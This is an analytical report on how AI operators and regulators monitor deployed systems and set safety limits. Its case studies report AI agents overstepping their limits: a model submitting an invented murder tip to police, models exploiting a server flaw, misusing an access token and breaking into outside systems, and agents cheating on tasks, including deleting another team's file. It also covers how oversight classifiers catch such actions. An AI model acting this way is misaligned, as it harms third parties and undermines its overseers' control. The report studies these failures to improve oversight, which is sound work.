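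A similar episode followed in April 2026, when users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company told Fortune (2026) that the problems "had specific technical causes", which it had documented in another postmortem, and that it had shipped the fixes. It rejected the charge that it had not been open with users. The complaints in both episodes turned out to have special causes, which is a good reason not to dismiss complaints as noise just because an overall average is steady.

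### Conversations about suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. The share of messages with such signs is lower, at 0.05%, even though that count also includes implicit signs.

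These figures describe the users. OpenAI measured the quality of ChatGPT's replies separately, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated version of GPT-5, released on 3 October, behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the version of 15 August.

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would therefore be wrong. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI gives only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies that did not fully comply with its guidelines.

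A 65% fall could be a fall from 1% to 0.35%, or from 20% to 7%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, 4,200 people a week would still get a poor reply at the lower rate and 84,000 at the higher. The failure rate could stay at either level indefinitely without triggering an alarm on a control chart. The relative figure shows that the replies improved. To judge whether they are now good enough, OpenAI or anyone else would need the absolute rate and a limit to compare it with.

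A general audit would seldom catch failures this rare. At the lower rate, the 4,200 people are about five in every million users, so a weekly audit of 10,000 randomly chosen users would find one of them about every 19 weeks. An operator has to identify the sensitive conversations first and audit those.

Detecting these users introduces errors. If 0.15% of users show these signs, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.10% of everyone else, more than two in five flagged users will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. In a 2026 follow-up, it added that signs of risk can be spread across many messages, so a detector that reads each message separately can easily miss them.

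Clinicians who assessed the same replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a small change in a measured failure rate may reflect who graded the replies.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the clearest example of a fault that no baseline would have revealed. Only after releasing the August version of GPT-5 did OpenAI create two tests, one for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania and one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The August version scored 27% on the first and 51% on the second. The October version scored 93% and 98%.

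The August version had the weakness from its first day, so the case best fits the "stable and unacceptable" category, and retraining the model, as OpenAI did, is the appropriate response. The October version followed seven weeks later, but the weakness may be considerably older than that. Clinicians also found that GPT-4o gave more undesired answers than the October version in all three areas they examined.

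The addendum lists scores for 13 categories of disallowed content. Twelve scores rose and one, for extremism, fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The addendum doesn't say how many prompts each test had, but if it was 1,000, a difference that small could easily be chance. It also gives no pass marks, so readers can't tell whether a score such as 0.706 for threatening harassment was good enough for release.

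### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, which describes seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

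This was an internal test, but the website and the murder were real. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it did so on 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

One false tip among a very large number of test runs would not visibly change any overall rate of violations, and checking a sample of runs would probably miss it. A reviewer who reads 1% of transcripts has a 99% chance of missing any particular one. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

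The written limit also had a gap, because Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. A monitor that checked each action against those instructions could have allowed the tip, though almost anyone would know that inventing evidence in a murder case is wrong. For an automated test on strangers' websites, a broader and simpler limit would have worked better, such as blocking every form submission unless a person has approved it.

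Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several other cases. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool, it found a flaw in the university's server and exploited the flaw to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

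Anthropic already had a baseline for similar behaviour. Its monitoring had found Claude circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, in which hugobowne summarises one of the company's system cards. That rate could still mean almost 1,000 cases in ten million completions, and it doesn't measure how serious each one was. While NASA had treated familiar foam damage as a reason to keep flying, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

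More serious incidents took even longer to find. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, was found only in August because the first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other incidents as serious.

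Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. Three in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, about 2,500 times as frequent. The smaller set is more relevant for estimating the risk, because Anthropic believed that Claude could have had internet access in those runs. If the limit is zero, the choice of set doesn't matter, because a single break-in exceeds it.

The false tip and the break-ins were unacceptable, but there are too few events to show whether the underlying rate had changed, so nobody can say whether they belong in the stable or the unstable row. Containing the problem first doesn't require knowing which. Anthropic has since built a classifier that enforces a limit on each action in its higher-risk evaluations. If a model tries to break out of a test environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

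### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Operators who have not set their own safety limit may be tempted to use the model's usual behaviour as one. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that shows how much usual behaviour can differ between models. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

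OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If an operator of each model audited 500 tasks a week and the rates held, the usual formula would give these control limits:

| Model | Usual rate | Control limits | A week that counts as routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0% to 2.0% | 9 tasks with cheating |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4.4% to 11.6% | 55 tasks with cheating |
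| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 56.3% to 69.3% | 340 tasks with cheating |

Fifteen cases of cheating in a week would set off an alarm for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because the count would be unusually high for Astra and suspiciously low for Flash. A customer who depends on honest results would want the same maximum number of cases whichever model the operator had bought.

Using the industry's usual behaviour as the limit is no safer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An operator that used those models' normal behaviour as its limit would have accepted some cheating.

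Even the best result on the tracker may not be acceptable. If a company's agents did 10,000 tasks a day and cheated at the tested rate of 0.8%, they would cheat on 80 tasks a day. That might be tolerable if they were drafting code for an engineer to check, but not if they could change a payroll. Somebody has to set the limit for each job according to how much harm cheating would do.

The averages can also hide which scenarios an agent cheats in. An agent would score 8.0% across 25 scenarios if it cheated every time in two of them and never in the rest. A company whose work resembled those two would see its agent cheat constantly. A rate of 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of just one scenario. Buyers therefore need the results for each scenario as well as the average.

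This evidence isn't enough to place any of the models in the table of four combinations. A single overall result for each model doesn't show whether its behaviour is stable, and the tracker ranks the models from low to high without defining an acceptable rate.

### What company reports leave out

The published accounts contain many figures, but seldom the ones needed to separate change from unacceptable behaviour.

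| Case | Usual level of the behaviour | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No sycophancy rate for either version | A rule in words, with no number |
| Anthropic's server faults | Share of requests affected in the worst hour, but no normal level of quality | A standard in words, with no number |
| ChatGPT and suicide | Share of users at risk and a relative fall in poor replies, but no absolute failure rate | No maximum failure rate |
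| False police tip | No rate of improper form submissions | Instructions that did not mention forms |

In each case, the company could fill most of the gap by publishing the number of failures, the number of times a failure could have occurred, the usual failure rate and how much it varies, and the limit that applied at the time. In some cases the company may not have had these figures. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it may have had no rate to publish.

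Companies also choose which incidents to describe. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to a news report summarised by Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it that its Gemini model had got into three companies' websites during a test in May 2026. A company that publishes more incidents than its rivals may be more open rather than less safe, so counting published incidents is a poor way to compare companies' safety. Requiring companies to report serious incidents could make the record more complete.

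The same selection affects the evidence on detection. Detection took three days for the GPT-4o update, about three weeks for Anthropic's server faults, 72 days for the false tip and around seven months for the January break-in. These delays are not typical, because companies have little reason to write a postmortem about a fault that their monitoring caught within minutes, and they can't write one about a fault that nobody has found. The cases are good evidence that particular gaps in monitoring exist, but not good evidence of how common those gaps are.

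AI companies explain their own failures, and outsiders can rarely check the explanations. Anthropic thinks Claude wrote the false tip as example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change its view. It withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a sensible reason, but without this information others cannot test Anthropic's account. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and argued that it showed the need for credible third-party verification.

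Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps even before the outsiders report anything. Anthropic was gathering material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found the transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed, and with them the January incident.

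## What laws, standards and company policies ask for

A law, standard or company policy can require an operator to record how its AI system normally behaves, to keep harm below a set limit, or both. Most documents that governed deployed AI in late 2026 call for monitoring without clearly separating the two. Those that call for a limit usually let the company that makes or runs the system set the number.

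### Baselines and thresholds at NIST

In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI. About 200 outside experts took part, as did staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) draws on the participants' remarks and 87 papers, and sorts the problems into gaps, barriers and open questions.

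They list "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a single gap. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines, and then wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. A deviation threshold is set by distance from the baseline, so it is a control limit. A team that followed this advice in the weekly audit would set its alarm at 0.59% and still have no safety limit.

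Another participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Such a plan is hard to write partly because there is no safety limit. Without one, a team that measures 0.65% one week knows to look for a cause, but not whether to contain the system first.

Rao and colleagues also divide monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system continues to work as intended. This definition combines the question of whether the system has changed with the question of whether its behaviour is acceptable, although a system can stay the same without ever having worked as intended. Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and guidelines. Practitioners mostly struggled with how to measure functionality and what to measure for compliance. This would make sense if engineers had methods for detecting change but nobody had told them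 what was acceptable, though the evidence is thin because relatively few remarks concerned compliance. The paper only describes these problems and does not require companies to address them.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places most of its duties on providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market. It is strictest about "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, for which it requires limits more clearly than baselines. Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand to suit the system's purpose. The Act gives no numbers, so providers choose their own.

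After release, the provider must monitor the system according to a written plan. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter IX*, the purpose of this "post-market monitoring" is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A provider could meet that description by comparing each month's results with its thresholds, without working out what is normal for the system. It would then be slow to notice the system getting worse while still within those thresholds. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the plan, including a template, and could ask for a baseline in that guidance.

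The Act also defines a "serious incident", which providers must report. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it directly or indirectly causes one of five outcomes:

- a death
- serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

None of the five outcomes depends on how the system usually behaves, so a single death meets the definition. But the definition covers consequences rather than outputs. If an assistant gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent and that person never uses them, probably none of the five outcomes has occurred. An operator that wants to act on near misses has to set its own limit on outputs.

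The Act's term for change is "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change to a system after its release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Changes that do neither don't count, so the definition is closer to a test for harmful shifts than to a control chart. It also leaves out changes around the system. If users start asking harder questions and the error rate triples, the system hasn't been modified, and only post-market monitoring would reveal the problem.

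The definitions have applied since February 2025, but most of the duties that use them do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed parts as sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not include the monitoring chapter. But monitoring means checking high-risk systems against the postponed requirements, so the monitoring chapter can have little effect until those requirements apply. The Commission's template is due only three months before the first of the new dates.

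General-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, fall under separate rules. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for their makers, with a safety chapter that covers the most advanced models. A company that signs the code divides each severe risk, such as help with chemical weapons, into measurable tiers. It then states how it will use those tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it is. The tiers work like a specification limit that the company sets for itself. They must describe what the model can do, and may also describe how it tends to behave.

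### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates the baseline from the limit more clearly. A manufacturer that retrains the AI in an approved medical device may need new permission for each significant change. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer can instead seek permission once, in advance, by submitting a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

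The testing part includes acceptance criteria, and the manufacturer should not release a version that fails them. The risk assessment compares each change with the device as it was before any of the changes. This fixed baseline avoids the weakness of a moving one, which can let a long series of small declines pass.

Suppose a device catches 90% of strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows retraining if the 95% confidence interval for the new detection rate lies entirely above 88%. A retrained version catches 273 of the 300 strokes in the test set, or 91%. It appears slightly better than the old version, but its interval starts below 88%, so it fails. If it caught 91% of 600 strokes, it would pass. The manufacturer has to report two separate comparisons, one with the old version and one with the 88% limit.

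These plans cover changes that the manufacturer makes, but performance can also fall because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics and data sources people use, what should trigger a closer look and how companies respond. The request was not guidance and set no requirements, so the FDA's approach to limits is more developed for planned updates than for everyday use.

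### Model risk at banks

US bank regulators issued guidance on monitoring statistical models in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Model Risk Management* (2025) shows that, before the change, the agency's examiners checked whether banks' policies covered accuracy targets and what to do if performance deteriorated.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains something like both a behavioural baseline and a safety limit. Under the guidance, banks monitor whether a model performs "as expected" when products, clients or markets change, which resembles comparing it with a baseline. If the model persistently deviates beyond the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. The bank sets both the expectation and the thresholds.

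Bank regulators come close to merging baselines and limits in one sentence of their guidance, where they write that validation, the checking of a model's reliability, can "inform judgments about acceptable performance ranges". Validation shows what a model can achieve, and a bank needs to know that before it promises anything. But if a bank takes its acceptable range from the validation results, it will accept whatever its model already does.

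The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A lending model that wrongly rejects good applicants in one district may cost the bank very little, so thresholds based on the bank's losses could miss the harm to those applicants. Anti-discrimination law may still apply, but the bank would have to monitor for discrimination separately.

The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, promised a request for information on banks' use of both.

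On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that takes its title from the Trump administration's name for AI. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may set monitoring thresholds based on a system's potential consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change.

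A control limit should be based on expected variability and a safety limit on potential consequences, so a single threshold that combines the two could fail at both purposes. In the weekly audit, the safety limit is 0.10% and the control limit is 0.59%. A compromise threshold of 0.35% would raise an alarm in most weeks when nothing had changed, and would still allow three and a half times the acceptable rate. The framework addresses rare failures better, because it suggests monitoring both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm.

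The OCC (2026) does not require banks to set a separate "risk appetite" for AI, meaning the amount of risk that a bank's board is willing to accept. It reasons that AI adds to existing risks, such as fraud and operational losses, and that banks should manage it as part of those. This is sensible, since a customer loses the same money whether a clerk or an AI agent misdirects a payment. But the bank still has to turn the board's figure into a limit for each system. If the board will accept $1 million a year in losses from misdirected payments, and each one costs $200 on average, the bank can tolerate 5,000 a year. For an agent that makes all of the bank's ten million payments a year, that is a safety limit of 0.05%, regardless of how often the agent currently makes mistakes.

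### The frameworks of AI companies

Leading AI developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The main thresholds in these frameworks concern capabilities, meaning what a model can do, which are unrelated to the capability indices used in factories.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" in a similar way, and adds alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy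 also links stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures describe how large a harm must be to fall under the framework, but none of the three frameworks sets a maximum rate for harmful answers, cheating or unauthorised actions in ordinary use.

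A capability threshold can't replace a limit on behaviour, because the two require different evidence. Testers find out whether a model can help build a weapon by trying as hard as they can to make it do so, and a few convincing successes may be enough to show that it can. An operator finds out how often a model misbehaves by counting failures in a representative sample of its work. Crossing a capability threshold doesn't mean that a model misbehaves, and a weak model might cheat on most of its tasks without crossing any. Thresholds are still useful for setting a limit on behaviour, because each failure can cause more damage when the model is more capable.

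Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. "Internal controls" is an accounting term for the procedures a company uses to make sure it follows its own rules, and is unrelated to control limits. By checking these procedures, an auditor can establish that a company investigates every breach of its limit, but not that the limit is low enough. Whether the auditors will do more than that depends on the standards.

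### Who should set the limits

Companies choose most of the numbers, even where a public body wrote the rules.

| Document | Baseline | Limit of acceptability | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST workshops | Listed as a gap | Only "deviation thresholds" from the baseline | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not explicitly required | Thresholds fixed before testing | Provider |
| EU code of practice | Not part of the decision to accept a risk | Criteria based on risk tiers | Developer |
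| FDA change plans | The device before the planned changes | Acceptance criteria | Manufacturer proposes, FDA approves |
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Expected performance | Performance thresholds | Bank |
| Company frameworks | Not part of the capability thresholds | Capability thresholds, with no rate of harmful behaviour | Developer |

The best argument for letting companies set their own limits is that they know their systems. A developer has the logs, knows which failures its tests can detect and can revise a limit within days. The right limit also depends on the use. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that metrics differ so much between uses that common monitoring tools are hard to build, and a single limit set by a regulator would probably be wrong for many uses.

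A company that sets its own limit usually knows how its system already performs. If its violation rate is 0.40%, it can meet a limit of 0.50% without changing anything, while a limit of 0.10% could delay a product by months. The company earns the revenue from releasing the product, but its users bear much of the harm. Competition adds to the pressure to set a loose limit. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures".

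Regulators don't profit from a release, but their rules have tended to be vague or late. The AI Act requires thresholds "appropriate" to a system's purpose, a word that is open to interpretation. Its requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply 16 months later than planned, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Manheim and co-authors that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". US bank regulators left generative AI out of their April guidance for much the same reason. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks have to face the risks anyway. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

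Safety limits are less likely to go out of date than most other rules. A requirement to use a particular test or filter may be obsolete within a year, but a limit of 0.05% on misdirected payments still applies when the model changes, because it is based on what customers and the bank can afford to lose. The way of measuring the rate will need updating, and so will the limit if the agent starts to handle much larger payments, but both are less work than rewriting the rules for each generation of models.

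A fixed public number also makes the underlying measure less reliable, because it puts developers under pressure to score well. Participants in NIST's workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law. A developer could train its model to pass the regulator's test without making it any safer in other situations. Outside testers can reduce this risk by drawing fresh samples from real use and keeping their test questions secret.

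The FDA's method is the most promising of those in use because it gives each side the work it is good at. The manufacturer uses its knowledge of the device to propose a numerical limit, and the regulator decides whether that limit is acceptable for patients. Both do this before they know how the next version will perform. The method would be harder to apply to a general assistant, which has no single intended use and may change every few weeks. For such an assistant, a regulator could approve limits for a short list of serious harms and let the operator set the rest.

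Control limits need no outside approval, since they come from the operator's own data and anyone with that data can check the calculation. For a safety limit, approval matters most when a company wants to relax it. A company could be free to tighten its limit at any time but need an outside body's agreement to loosen it. It could then lower the limit as the system improved, but could not raise it on its own after a run of bad months.
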